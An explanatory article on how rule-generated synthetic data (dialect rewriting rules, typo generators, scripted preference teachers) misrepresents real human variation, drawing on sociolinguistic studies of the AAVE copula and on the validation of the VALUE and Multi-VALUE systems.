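# When rule-generated synthetic data misrepresents real human variation

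## What is rule-generated data about people?

Rule-generated data about people is text, behaviour or judgements that a program produces by following instructions someone wrote by hand, such as a template, a grammar, a set of rewriting rules or a formula. Researchers use it where they lack real data, meaning text, behaviour or judgements from people who were not following the generator's rules. It is one kind of synthetic data, which *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026), following a report for the Royal Society, defines as data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates to solve a data science task. The task matters because the same data can be good enough for one task and misleading for another. For example, a file of invented customers can be used to test whether a database crashes, but it is a poor guide to what customers are like.

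It is hard to write rules that describe how people behave, because people differ from one another and the same person talks, types and chooses differently from one moment to the next. Engineers still test and train AI systems on data generated by such rules, so it matters how much of this variation the data captures.

### Three small examples

*VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses rules to turn Standard American English (SAE), the usual starting text for such systems, into African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety that many African Americans speak. For one rule, software labels every word with its part of speech, then deletes a present-tense "is" or "are" if the surrounding grammar allows it, so "We are better than before" becomes "We better than before". Leaving out the verb is a feature of AAVE, meaning a recognisable way in which it differs from other varieties.

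Rules can also generate typing errors. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a program that adds errors to a clean sentence, such as "Colorless green ideas smell furiously." The program picks a word at random, with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so "furiously" (nine letters) is about a third more likely to be picked than "green" (five). It then picks a position in the word, favouring later letters, and makes one of four changes. It can replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("ideaa"), add a letter ("greenm"), drop one ("Coorless") or swap two adjacent letters that a trained typist would hit with different hands ("furioulsy").

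In the last example, the rule produces a judgement. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses simulated robots that learn from a teacher who watches two short clips of movement and picks the better one. A formula, called a scripted teacher, can replace this teacher. The simulation already assigns a number, the reward, to every moment of movement. The formula adds up the rewards in each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the preferred one. If clip A earns 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 over three moments and clip B earns 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the totals are 1.3 and 1.1, so the formula labels A as preferred. A person might have preferred B for its strong start, or found the two clips too similar to choose between.

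### Why people make it

The most obvious reason to use rule-generated data is cost. Lambert (2025), in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of one from a language model at under a cent. A formula that adds up rewards costs practically nothing. Rules are also faster. Lee and colleagues used scripted teachers because waiting for human answers makes it impractical to test many learning methods quickly.

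Rule-generated data also comes with known answers. Ziems and colleagues started from GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tasks with an answer for each item. If one sentence follows from another in SAE, it should still follow after a rewrite that preserves the meaning, so nobody has to label the new item. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), which tests language models with six kinds of keyboard error, keeps the errors out of numbers so that the correct answer to a sum stays correct. In the robot case, the designers know the true reward, so they can measure exactly how well a robot has learned from its teacher. They could not do this with a human teacher, because nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head.

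Rule-generated data is also attractive because a researcher can switch on one feature, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many right answers become wrong. Recordings of real conversation rarely allow this, because features tend to occur together and to vary with topic and speaker.

Sometimes real data exists, but the law or a contract restricts its use. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) describes such restrictions on Korean dialect data. Licensed users can access conversations from five regions and release models trained on them, but they may not pass on the conversations or send them abroad. Medical records raise a similar problem. Synthea, a popular generator of artificial patient records, uses rules that describe the course of a simulated patient's life. *Automatic Extraction of Rules for Generating Synthetic Patient Data*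 (2025) notes that such rules contain only statistical information and so are usually not subject to specific data protection requirements. According to the paper, writing good rules also takes expert knowledge and realistic sample data, so they are harder to get right when real data is scarce.

*Generative Models for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists privacy, the cost of labelling and "long-tail distributions" among the motives for using synthetic data. The last is a problem for rule-generated data because it refers to the many cases that each occur only rarely, which a rule-writer is least likely to have seen.

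### From preferences to a trained system

The robot formula produces preference data, meaning records of which of two outputs a judge preferred. Such records play a large part in training today's chatbots, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. As Lambert explains, it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, so developers collect comparisons and train a model on them to score answers.

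The standard recipe begins with a language model that can already answer questions. It writes two answers to the same prompt, a judge picks one, and the developers repeat this across many prompts. They then train a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. In the usual version, if answers A and B get scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is

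1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the final stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

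The judges don't need to be present in that final stage. Their preferences reach the trained system only through the scores, which can reflect only the comparisons used to produce them. If a rule made those comparisons, the system learns from that rule's criterion for "better". Lambert gives an example from text generation. Someone asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, then asks again without the letter condition. The first poem goes into the data as the preferred one. The label records which poem follows the instruction, and it would be the same even if the other poem were lovelier.

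### Four things the data can get wrong

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety of language as a population of texts, delimited by who produced them, in what setting and when. A corpus is a sample from such a population, and it can be a poor one. For example, a few transcripts and emails from Great Britain do represent British English, "just not very well". Rule-generated text is not a sample, so how closely it resembles the population depends entirely on what the rule-writer put in. It can misrepresent which forms occur, how often they occur, what their rate depends on, and how people differ.

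Coverage is the share of what people produce that the rules can also produce. A program whose only rule deletes "is" and "are" will never turn "There is some milk in the fridge" into "It's some milk in the fridge", which is also good AAVE. Applying the rules more often does not increase coverage. Han raised the probability of applying the Korean rules to 100%, but the output still contained fewer dialect words than real speech because the rules could not produce words missing from their list.

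Rules can also misrepresent how often people use a feature. *African American English speaking 2nd graders, verbal–s, and educational achievement* points out that "She is making coffee" and "She making coffee" both belong to AAVE. A rule that deletes the verb at every opportunity can therefore produce acceptable sentences that together don't resemble anyone's speech. Feature density measures how often features occur in a stretch of text. To stress-test language models, Ziems and colleagues made as many changes as their rules allowed, and they acknowledge that the resulting density may look exaggerated.

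A rule can match the overall rate of a feature and still be wrong in particular contexts, because the rate depends on the feature's surroundings, which is called conditioning. The rate depends partly on the neighbouring words. In the speech samples behind *Marking of Tense and Agreement in Language Samples by Children*, children left out "are" at a higher rate than "is", so a rule that applied the overall rate to both would be wrong for each. The rate also depends on the listener. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only 48 of the more than 220 interviews in a public collection, those in which an African American interviewer had a close relationship with the speaker, because speakers may shift towards more standard forms with a stranger or with an interviewer who is not African American.

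Rules for generating typing errors can fail at conditioning even when coverage is not a problem. Zhao and colleagues compared their keyboard-aware program with a naive one that makes the same four kinds of change but ignores the keyboard layout. Random replacement can produce any neighbouring-key slip a real typist makes, but it is just as likely to replace an m with a q. On average, English-speaking readers judged 10 of 15 sentences from the keyboard-aware program natural, compared with 4.79 of 15 from the naive one.

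People also differ from one another. In *Impact of dialect use on a basic component of learning to read*, children who repeated a set of sentences produced 11 AAVE features on average, but individual children ranged from 5 to 20. *From English to “Englishes”* adds that an individual African American's speech may contain none of these features. Judgements vary too. Two people can watch the same pair of robot clips and disagree about which is better, while a formula that adds up rewards produces a single answer for everyone.

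### Ten speakers and one average

Rule-generated data can match a group's average while misrepresenting the individuals in it. Suppose ten speakers of AAVE each produce 20 sentences in which they could leave out "is" or "are", and together they leave it out in 80 of the 200 sentences, or 40%. A designer who knows only that figure writes a rule that deletes the verb with a probability of 40%, then uses it to generate 20 sentences for each of ten simulated speakers.

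| Speaker | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speakers: verbs left out, of 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 8 |
| Rule: verbs left out, of 20 (expected) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Although both rows average 8, no real speaker falls between 6 and 10. The simulated speakers will vary somewhat by chance, but about three-quarters of them will fall in that range. Only one in twenty will leave out four verbs or fewer, as six of the ten real speakers do, and roughly one in 600 will leave out 15 or more, as speakers G to J do. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that in group research generally, the average may describe few individuals when they fall into two or three clusters.

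The error matters once someone relies on the data. For example, a program might misinterpret speakers who leave out the verb in at least three-quarters of their sentences. It would fail for four of the ten real speakers, but testing it on the ten simulated speakers would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

A better rule would draw a separate rate for each simulated speaker and keep to it. But the designer needs recordings of individual speakers to know which rates to draw, and the rule was written because recordings were lacking. For the Korean data, Han draws a new density of dialect forms for each sentence from the range found in real speech, reasoning that a fixed setting gives text "more uniform than reality". This restores the variety among sentences, but it would not restore the differences between speakers in the toy population, because a speaker whose density is drawn at random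 for each sentence still drifts towards the average over 20 sentences.

### Rules and language models

A language model can also produce synthetic data by writing a message in a dialect, playing a customer in a conversation or choosing between two answers, but this data is not rule-generated. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) cites a taxonomy that separates data produced by human-designed logic from data produced by a large model trained on data. People can find what a set of rules omits by reading the rules, but they can find what a language model omits only by comparing its output with real data.

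A model's output may vary more than that of a short list of rules. When Ziems and colleagues compared their rules with a dialect-writing system built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the system's output was more diverse, but it sometimes invented details or dropped important ones. Models have since become far more dependable. Lambert dates the change to the GPT-4 generation in 2023, after which developers could rely on models both to write training data and to judge it. Lambert's rule of thumb is that synthetic preference data has much less noise than human preference data but much more bias, meaning that its errors all go in the same direction. A scripted teacher with no randomness is the extreme case, because it repeats the same mistake every time it is given the same clips.

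The question of lost variation applies to both rules and models, which are examined here in that order. The two are often used together. Han had a language model write ordinary Korean sentences, which dialect rules then converted. The rules came from recorded conversation, but the model wrote in a written style, and the rules applied only 39% as often as they did in real speech. When the model was told to write the way people talk, that figure rose to about 80%.

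## What does real variation in speech look like?

Since the 1960s, linguists have been counting the forms people use in everyday speech. One of the features they have studied most is the copula ("is" or "are") in AAVE, which speakers can use in full ("She is happy"), contract ("She's happy") or leave out ("She happy"). A realistic rule for this feature would need to reflect how often speakers make each choice and what the choice depends on.

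### One speaker, several forms

Labov (1969), in *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula*, argued against two views of AAVE. Some linguists in the 1960s thought that it had no present-tense "be" at all, like Hebrew. Another view was that people who sometimes said "is" and sometimes left it out were mixing two dialects. Labov's evidence came mostly from recordings of boys and young men in Harlem, made in individual interviews and in conversations with their friends.

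Labov began with the places where AAVE speakers always keep the verb "be". They said "You got to be good" and "That's what he is", never "You got to good" or "That's what he". SAE speakers cannot contract "is" at the end of a sentence either, so they don't say "That's what he's". Labov concluded that AAVE speakers can leave out "is" and "are" wherever SAE speakers can contract them, and nowhere else. This is easier to explain if AAVE has the verb and its speakers sometimes drop it.

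The recordings were also evidence against the idea of mixing. Where the verb could be left out or kept, every speaker, whatever their age, sometimes left it out and sometimes kept it. This was true even in excited talk among friends, where borrowed standard forms should be rare. How often speakers left the verb out also depended on the subject. In interviews, the Thunderbirds, a group aged 10 to 12, left out "is" 51% of the time after a pronoun ("he wild") but 12% of the time after other subjects. Every AAVE-speaking group Labov counted left it out more often after pronouns, both in interviews and in more casual talk.

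This regularity depends partly on whom Labov counted. The figures for the boys come from full members of their groups. He also studied people on the margins, many of whom did mix dialects, but left them out of these counts.

### Where there is no choice

Before calculating how often speakers leave out the verb "be", a linguist has to decide which sentences to count. Rickford, Ball and colleagues (1991), in *Rappin on the copula coffin*, studied about 30 AAVE speakers in East Palo Alto, a low-income and mainly African American community in California. In one story, 14-year-old Tinky Gates could have used or omitted the verb seven times and omitted it every time, as in "we still at the middle school". The researchers set aside six other present-tense cases in the story. Three involve "am", which AAVE speakers almost always keep ("I'm"), and two involve "ain't". The sixth is "Tanya stupid",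 which is hard to tell from "Tanya's stupid" in fast speech. If someone counted all six as sentences with the verb, Tinky's rate of omission would fall from 100% to 54%.

The choice of which cases to count also affects the results for the whole collection. Rickford and colleagues counted 1,424 cases and set aside about 2,000. Speakers left the verb out in 53% of those they counted. If the verb was present in all the others, including them would cut the rate to about 22%. It would also hide the effect of context, because context could make no difference in most of the combined cases.

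The same sentences can give different rates, depending on the calculation. Labov reasoned that speakers contract the verb before they drop it, so only contracted verbs can be dropped. His method therefore divides the number of missing verbs by the number of missing and contracted verbs combined, which gives 67% for East Palo Alto instead of 53%. Both figures are correct, but someone who used the 67% figure to delete two-thirds of all eligible verbs in a text would delete too many.

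### The variable rule

Grammars of the time allowed a rule to be obligatory or optional. Labov thought "optional" was too vague for choices as regular as these and proposed the variable rule, which states how likely speakers are to choose one form over another in each context. Labov's own formula added or subtracted an amount for each feature of the context. Rickford and colleagues used a later version, which multiplies odds and so keeps every probability between 0 and 1:

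p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × p₁ / (1 − p₁) × p₂ / (1 − p₂) × …

Here p is the probability that the speaker leaves the verb out, p₀ is the baseline, and p₁, p₂ and so on are weights for features of the context. A weight of .5 gives odds of 1, so it changes nothing. Weights above .5 make a missing verb more likely, and weights below .5 make it less likely. A program finds the baseline and weights that best fit the recordings.

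In East Palo Alto, the weight was 0.29 before a noun phrase ("She my teacher") and 0.77 before "gonna" ("She gonna win"). Suppose the baseline is 0.3, or odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43.

- Before a noun phrase, the weight's odds are .29/.71, or 0.41. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.41 gives odds of about 0.18, which is a probability of 15%.
- Before "gonna", the weight's odds are .77/.23, or 3.35. Multiplying 0.43 by 3.35 gives odds of about 1.43, which is a probability of 59%.

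Other features of the context also multiply the odds. The same analysis gave "are" a weight of .67 and "is" .33, so the 59% before "gonna" becomes about 74% in "They gonna win" and 41% in "She gonna win". The baseline of 0.3 is only for illustration. Using Labov's method of counting, Rickford and colleagues estimated a baseline of .62, which raises the figures to 40% before a noun phrase and 85% before "gonna".

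The multiplication assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the others are. Labov checked this by looking at pronoun subjects and other subjects separately. The words that came next had similar effects with both kinds of subject, although one group, the Jets, departed from the usual order of effects when the subject was not a pronoun.

The formula can't show whether speakers have a mental rule that deletes "is" or one that inserts it, because the two accounts predict the same rates if the baseline and every weight are subtracted from 1. Rickford and colleagues find an insertion rule more plausible for teenagers like Tinky, who seldom use the verb.

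### Nine sets of recordings

If the effect of the next word were an accident of one set of recordings, it should disappear in others. *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence* (Bender, 2004) reproduces figures from nine data sets, where higher numbers mean that speakers left the verb out more readily.

| Speakers | Noun phrase ("a nurse") | Place ("out there") | Adjective ("real nice") | Verb in -ing ("fighting") | "Gonna" |
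|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Thunderbirds ("is") | .23 | .36 | .48 | .66 | .88 |
| New York, Jets ("is") | .32 | .52 | .36 | .74 | .93 |
| New York, Cobras ("is") | .14 | .31 | .72 | .59 | .78 |
| Detroit, working class | .37 | .44 | .47 | .50 | .79 |
| Los Angeles ("is") | .32 | .29 | .56 | .66 | .69 |
| Los Angeles ("are") | .25 | .69 | .35 | .62 | .64 |
| Texas, children | .12 | .19 | .25 | .41 | .89 |
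| Texas, adults | .09 | .15 | .14 | .73 | .68 |
| East Palo Alto | .29 | .42 | .47 | .66 | .77 |

Only four of the nine rows rise steadily from left to right, and the figures for places and adjectives often change order. But in every row, both kinds of verb on the right have higher figures than noun phrases. Bender argues that speakers must learn such a widespread pattern, unless it follows from something else in the language or its use.

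The order of the figures within a row of the table is more informative than the differences between communities, because the rows don't all use the same measure. Bender describes all the figures except Detroit's as weights, but in Labov's paper those for the Thunderbirds and Jets are simple proportions.

The last column may also combine two pronunciations. Alim (2005), in *'You Know My Steez'*, counted "gon" and "gonna" separately in the speech of four Black teenagers. The weight was .94 before "gon" and only .11 before "gonna". In these recordings, at least, the high rate occurred only before "gon".

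### Social class

The Detroit figures come from a 1969 study by the linguist Walt Wolfram, who compared working-class and middle-class African Americans. Bender gives them in two tables that disagree. The table of nine data sets has 37% for noun phrases and 47% for adjectives among working-class speakers, while a second table has these the other way round. Rickford and colleagues, who checked some of Wolfram's printed columns against the accompanying graphs, also give 37% for noun phrases and 47% for adjectives. The headings in Bender's second table therefore appear to be swapped. With that corrected, the shares of missing verbs are:

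| What follows the verb | Middle class | Working class |
|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase | 1.6% | 36.5% |
| Adjective | 4.2% | 47.3% |
| Place | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Verb in -ing | 11.3% | 50.0% |
| "Gonna" | 33.3% | 78.9% |

Working-class speakers left the verb out more often in every context, but class also seems to change how much the context matters. The odds of a missing verb were higher before "gonna" than before a noun phrase, by a factor of about 6.5 among working-class speakers and about 31 among middle-class speakers. The middle-class figure is uncertain because one of the rates behind it is only 1.6%. Wolfram suggested that a missing verb carries less stigma before "gonna". If so, speakers who want to avoid stigmatised forms would have less reason to include the verb there.

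### Who is listening

The same person's rate also changes with the situation. The oldest explanation is that people use more standard forms when they pay more attention to their speech. Wolfram's Detroit speakers fit this account. According to Alim's summary, they left the verb out 41.8% of the time in interviews but only 7.9% when reading aloud.

Bell, in *Language style as audience design*, proposed instead that speakers mainly respond to their listeners. On this theory, topic matters because people associate it with a type of listener, so someone might talk about school a little as they would talk to a teacher. In a 1994 study, John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox tested the theory using several interviews with Foxy Boston, a teenager from East Palo Alto (summarised in Rickford 2015, *African American Vernacular English in California*). In 1990 Foxy spoke with a Black woman she knew, with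 other local teenagers present, and left out "is" or "are" 70% of the time (197 of 283 cases). In 1991 she spoke alone with a white graduate student she did not know, and the rate was 40% (70 of 176).

Foxy also left the -s off verbs such as "walks" 73% of the time in the first interview and 36% in the second. But only three of the five features the researchers examined changed significantly. The listener affected her speech more than the topic did, as Bell predicted, but only when the researchers excluded comparisons with fewer than thirty cases. The two interviews differed in the interviewer's race, familiarity and the number of people present, so they cannot show which of these mattered most.

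Alim's study separates two of these influences, race and familiarity. The four teenagers each talked with the same eight strangers from Stanford, who differed in race, gender and knowledge of hip-hop. The teenagers left the verb out 11% of the time with the white strangers and 37% with the Black strangers. In a separate recording among Black friends, the rate was 80%.

Some earlier studies had found little change of this kind. In Los Angeles, John Baugh found that neither familiarity nor a shared dialect significantly affected how often speakers left out "is". Alim suspects that age explains the difference, because Baugh recorded adults. Labov's work complicates this explanation, because he thought that such shifts became important only in late adolescence and adulthood. The Oscar Brothers, aged 16 to 18, left out "is" after a pronoun 15% of the time in interviews and 64% in group sessions,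 while the rate for the younger Jets hardly changed.

### Individuals and their groups

Rickford and colleagues also give figures for six people from East Palo Alto.

| Speaker | Age | "Is" or "are" missing | Plural -s missing | Past tense unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Carbon | 88 | 19% | 12% | 20% |
| Penelope Johnson | 76 | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| Dotsy Boston | 42 | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| Paula Gates | 38 | 35% | 1% | 12% |
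| Tinky Gates | 15 | 81% | 11% | 11% |
| Foxy Boston | 14 | 90% | 13% | 9% |

The six speakers' rates of leaving out "is" and "are" average 43%, but no speaker's rate falls between 35% and 81%. Foxy left the verb out five times as often as her mother, Dotsy. The six also cannot be ranked from least to most dialectal overall. John Carbon, who was 88, seldom left out "is" or "are" but left the past tense unmarked about twice as often as Foxy. A generator with a single setting for "more dialect" could not reproduce both speakers' patterns.

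Individuals also change over time. Rickford reports that Foxy's rate had fallen from 90% to 35% by age 34, and Tinky's from 81% to 54% by 35. Researchers who re-interviewed them attribute this to growing up rather than to a change in the community's speech. Foxy's rate fell first for "is", from 79% to 44% between 1987 and 1990, while her rate for "are" only fell from 99% to 86%, so her weights changed along with her baseline.

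Alim found that people also differ in how they respond to a listener. All four teenagers left the verb out more with Black strangers than with white ones, but only the two boys responded significantly to the stranger's gender. When Alim pooled the teenagers' speech, the white man who knew hip-hop ranked fourth among the eight strangers for how often the teenagers left the verb out, but he did not rank fourth for any individual teenager.

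### Speech and identity

A speaker's age, class and listener don't explain every difference in speech. Mallinson and Childs, in *Communities of practice in sociolinguistic description*, studied eight Black women with similar backgrounds in one small Appalachian community. The women belonged to two social groups whose grammar differed significantly. A rule that assigned speech by age, sex, race and region would have treated all eight alike.

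One explanation is that people vary their speech to present themselves in a certain way. Wolfram and Schilling (2015), in *Dialects and Style*, call this approach "speaker design" and link it, along with the accounts based on attention and audience, to the linguist Penelope Eckert's three "waves" of research on variation. The later work looks at what a form of speech contributes to a person's identity and relationships within a stretch of conversation. For example, a Texas saleswoman shifted into a Southern drawl with potential customers because it helped her sell. The listener matters here too, but she used the drawl for her own purpose.

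Rickford and colleagues give a similar explanation for the teenagers in East Palo Alto. They think the teenagers used AAVE partly to assert their ethnicity and youth, under pressure from friends not to "act white". Such motives are harder to measure than the next word in a sentence. Alim connects one girl's especially large shift between Black and white listeners with her strong views on race, but says the link needs more research.

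### Can listeners hear the pattern?

If a missing verb has a social meaning, that meaning might be stronger where the verb is rarely missing. Bender tested this with 35 listeners at a community college in California. They heard recordings, each about two and a half seconds long, of women who spoke both AAVE and SAE saying sentences such as "She teachin me piano" and "She my piano teacher", with and without "'s". The listeners rated each speaker on seven scales, including how confident, educated and reliable she sounded.

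On average, listeners gave higher ratings on every scale except "comical" when the verb was present. Bender mainly wanted to know whether the next word changed the size of this effect. AAVE speakers leave the verb out less often before a noun phrase, so "She my piano teacher" should have sounded worse than "She teachin me piano". Likewise, "She's teachin me piano" should have sounded better than "She's my piano teacher".

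Both predictions held among four African Americans who knew AAVE but did not identify as speakers of it. Among the eleven AAVE speakers, only the second prediction held, and the difference was significant in the opposite direction when the verb was missing. None of the other three groups of listeners showed the predicted effect. Bender takes the results as preliminary evidence that people familiar with AAVE know the pattern without being aware of it, but considers the sample too small to be conclusive.

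This evidence is limited. Bender tested the effect of the next word only on scales where a listener had already responded to the missing verb, which left seven of the eleven AAVE speakers. All the ratings were of a single set of sentences about a piano teacher, so their particular wording could have produced the difference. The setting may also have affected the ratings. A white researcher ran the test at the listeners' own college, and Bender suspects that some AAVE speakers judged the voices by the standards they thought the wider community would apply.

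## How do hand-written rules imitate a dialect, and where do they fail?

One way to generate text in a dialect is to turn each grammatical feature that linguists have described into a rule that a computer can apply. *VALUE* (Ziems and colleagues) did this for 11 features of AAVE, and *Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 189 features and 50 dialects of English. Both teams asked speakers to judge the results, so there is evidence about which parts of the approach work.

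### How a rule rewrites a sentence

Both systems start from a sentence in SAE. A software tool called a parser labels each word's part of speech and works out which words depend on which. The program then searches this analysis for the grammatical pattern that triggers a rule. If it finds the pattern, it rewrites that part of the sentence and moves on to the next rule.

For example, two VALUE rules turn "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". One removes the verb ending that goes with "he", "she" or "it", so "doesn't" becomes "don't". The other applies when a negated verb has an indefinite noun as its object, so "a camera" becomes "no camera". "The camera" would stay as it is.

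Some Multi-VALUE rules rearrange the whole sentence. One imitates a passive from Colloquial Singapore English, turning "John was scolded by his boss" into "John give his boss scold". The program looks for a passive verb with both a subject ("John") and an agent ("his boss"). It keeps the subject, then adds "give", the agent, and the plain form of the verb. It leaves "John was scolded" alone because that sentence has no agent.

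VALUE also replaces words. The team trained a model on tweets, used it to find pairs of words that differ mainly in dialect, and removed the bad matches by hand, which left 1,988 pairs. If an SAE word has several counterparts, the program picks one at random with equal probability. "Sister" is therefore as likely to become "sista" as "sis", whatever the sentence is about. "Probably" can become "prolly" or "def", even though "def" usually means "definitely".

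Ziems and colleagues used the rules to find out which AAVE features cause a model to make errors. They tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on whether one sentence followed from another, then added one feature at a time to the items it had answered correctly. Double negatives caused errors on 6.9% of 625 items, missing auxiliary verbs on 4.2% of 1,477, and changed verb endings on 2.9% of 1,526. Sentences such as "Won't nothing be enough" had the highest error rate, 9.1%, but that was one error in 11 items.

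This experiment only requires that each new sentence is possible in AAVE and means the same as the original, so it doesn't matter how often anyone would say it. Frequency matters when researchers use the rules together to produce text that stands in for a whole community's.

### Expert ratings as probabilities

Multi-VALUE takes its frequencies from eWAVE, an online atlas in which specialists rate 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. The program converts each rating into a probability.

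| eWAVE rating | Meaning | Probability in Multi-VALUE |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| B | Neither pervasive nor extremely rare | 60% |
| C | Exists, but is extremely rare | 30% |
| D | Known to be absent | 0% |

The passive with "give" is rated A in Colloquial Singapore English and C in Philippine English, and is absent from most other dialects. A rating of C means that a feature is "extremely rare", yet the program uses this passive about 30% of the time when it imitates Philippine English. An A covers both features that speakers must use and features that they merely use a lot, but the program treats them all as compulsory.

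The numbers come from the atlas, which uses them for a different purpose. In *Introduction*, Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret use weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3 to summarise how pervasive a feature is across the varieties that have it. For example, if two varieties rate a feature A, one rates it B and one rates it C, its score is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 4, or 72.5%. The score averages ratings, and the weights don't come from counts of how often people use a feature. The editors call the weights one choice among many and say they need further testing. They also say that contributors drew the line between ratings in different places, and that most ratings reflect one expert's judgement because recordings are scarce or missing.

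Each dialect also has only one profile. eWAVE's profile of *Urban African American Vernacular English* covers more than 30 million speakers in cities from New York to Los Angeles. Kortmann and colleagues warn that a profile is unlikely to match any particular subgroup perfectly, and that ratings of B and C are especially likely to hide systematic differences within a variety. A feature might get a B because everyone uses it sometimes, or because some people use it constantly and others never do. Multi-VALUE assigns it a 60% probability in both cases.

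### One rate for "is"

Multi-VALUE has five separate rules for leaving out "is" and "are": before a noun phrase, an adjective, a place, a verb in -ing and "gonna". In principle, it could reproduce the effect of the next word by giving each rule its own probability, but the ratings in the eWAVE atlas are too coarse. For an older form of the dialect, eWAVE's *Datapoint Earlier African American Vernacular English/Deletion of copula be* gives a B before noun phrases. eWAVE also gives a B before adjectives and before places, so all three contexts get 60%.

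In modern AAVE, a single rate of 60% would omit the verb too often before noun phrases and too rarely before "gonna". Working-class speakers in Detroit left it out 37% of the time before a noun phrase and 79% of the time before "gonna", and Rickford and colleagues found a similar contrast in East Palo Alto. Separate rates for each grammatical context could fix this wherever someone has recorded and counted enough speech. They could not reproduce the listener's influence, because the rules respond only to grammar and a written sentence doesn't show who was listening. Foxy Boston, for example, left the verb out much less often in her interview with a stranger.

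### Five features at once

Multi-VALUE defines a dialect as a set of correlated features, but its rules are deliberately independent of one another so that researchers can study features separately or in any combination. The program accounts for correlation when it selects which features belong to a dialect, but not when it selects which of them appear together in a particular text.

Suppose a dialect has five features, each with a probability of 50%, and a message has one place for each. If the rules apply each feature independently, the chance that all five appear is (1/2)^5, or 1 in 32. The chance that none appear is the same, so only 1 message in 16 falls at either extreme. But if half the real writers use all five features and the other half use none, every real message falls at one extreme or the other.

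| Features in the message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 3% | 16% | 31% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Writers at the extremes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Every feature occurs in half of the messages in both rows, so checking the features one by one would reveal no difference. But a program that misreads messages with four or more features will fail on 19% of the synthetic messages and 50% of the real ones. The mismatch grows when each person writes several messages. Half of the real writers could send ten messages in a row without using any of the features, while independent rules have about a one in a thousand trillion chance of producing such a run.

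Real speakers vary less regularly than the writers in the second row. Some features become more or less frequent together, as two of Foxy Boston's did between her interviews, but others vary independently. A generator would need data on which features are linked, which eWAVE doesn't provide because it rates each feature separately.

### What speakers approved

To check VALUE, Ziems and colleagues worked with AAVE speakers in Atlanta through Georgia Tech's DataWorks initiative. Three speakers judged each of 2,556 rewritten sentences. For every grammatical rule tested, a majority approved at least 91% of its changes.

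The speakers agreed with one another less than these figures suggest. All three approved only 58% of the changes that turned "there is" into "it's" or "dey", while a majority approved 91%. Their agreement scored 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote gives a single verdict on each rule, which helps find faulty rules but removes differences between speakers that a realistic dataset would need to keep.

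Multi-VALUE had a larger test, in which 72 speakers of ten dialects judged about 19,000 sentence pairs. This produced accuracy figures for 92 of its 189 rules. Of these, 74 scored above 95%, 16 scored between 85% and 95%, and two scored lower, including the rule that leaves out "is" before "gonna", at 83%. The team writes on the project's website that over 80% of its rules are more than 95% accurate. This is true of the 92 rules with figures, but the 74 rules that scored above 95% are only 39% of the full set. The rules without figures include the ones that leave out "is" before noun phrases, adjectives and places.

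Twenty-nine of the judges spoke Chicano English, a variety associated with Mexican American communities, but only one spoke urban AAVE. The paper still counts 79 urban AAVE features as validated. Since each sentence needed three judges, the evidence for most of these features probably comes from speakers of other dialects, who may use the same constructions in different circumstances.

To take part, people first had to pass a short quiz showing that their judgements matched published descriptions of the dialect they said they spoke. This kept out people who were guessing or had claimed a dialect they didn't know. It may also have kept out real speakers whose grammar differed from the published descriptions, who are the people most likely to object to rules based on those descriptions.

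### Possible is not the same as common

Multi-VALUE asked its judges whether the words and their order "look like something you could say". A speaker can honestly answer yes about a sentence they would say once a year. AAVE speakers use both "She a teacher" and "She is a teacher", so they could approve either one.

Even if every speaker judged all of a program's sentences grammatical, those judgments would not test whether it uses each form as often as real speakers do. One program might leave out "is" in all 100 sentences where it could come before a noun phrase, while another leaves it out in 37, the rate found among working-class speakers in Detroit. A judge who accepts both forms would give both programs a score of 100%. Telling them apart would require counting the forms and comparing the totals with real speech.

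Approving sentences does reveal when a rule is applied outside its proper context. VALUE's rule for possessives can turn "Rolanda's bed" into "Rolanda bed", which is good AAVE, but it would also remove the 's from the brand name Reese's Pieces. Ziems and colleagues found similar errors in idioms and inverted questions, and suggested handling them as special cases in future versions.

### Spelling and social fit

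The Atlanta speakers also disliked some spellings that the team had taken from the linguistics literature, especially "dey" for "there are". Some suggested "dey're" instead. Linguists developed many of their spellings to transcribe interviews, so a rule that describes speech correctly may still produce spellings that speakers never use in their own messages.

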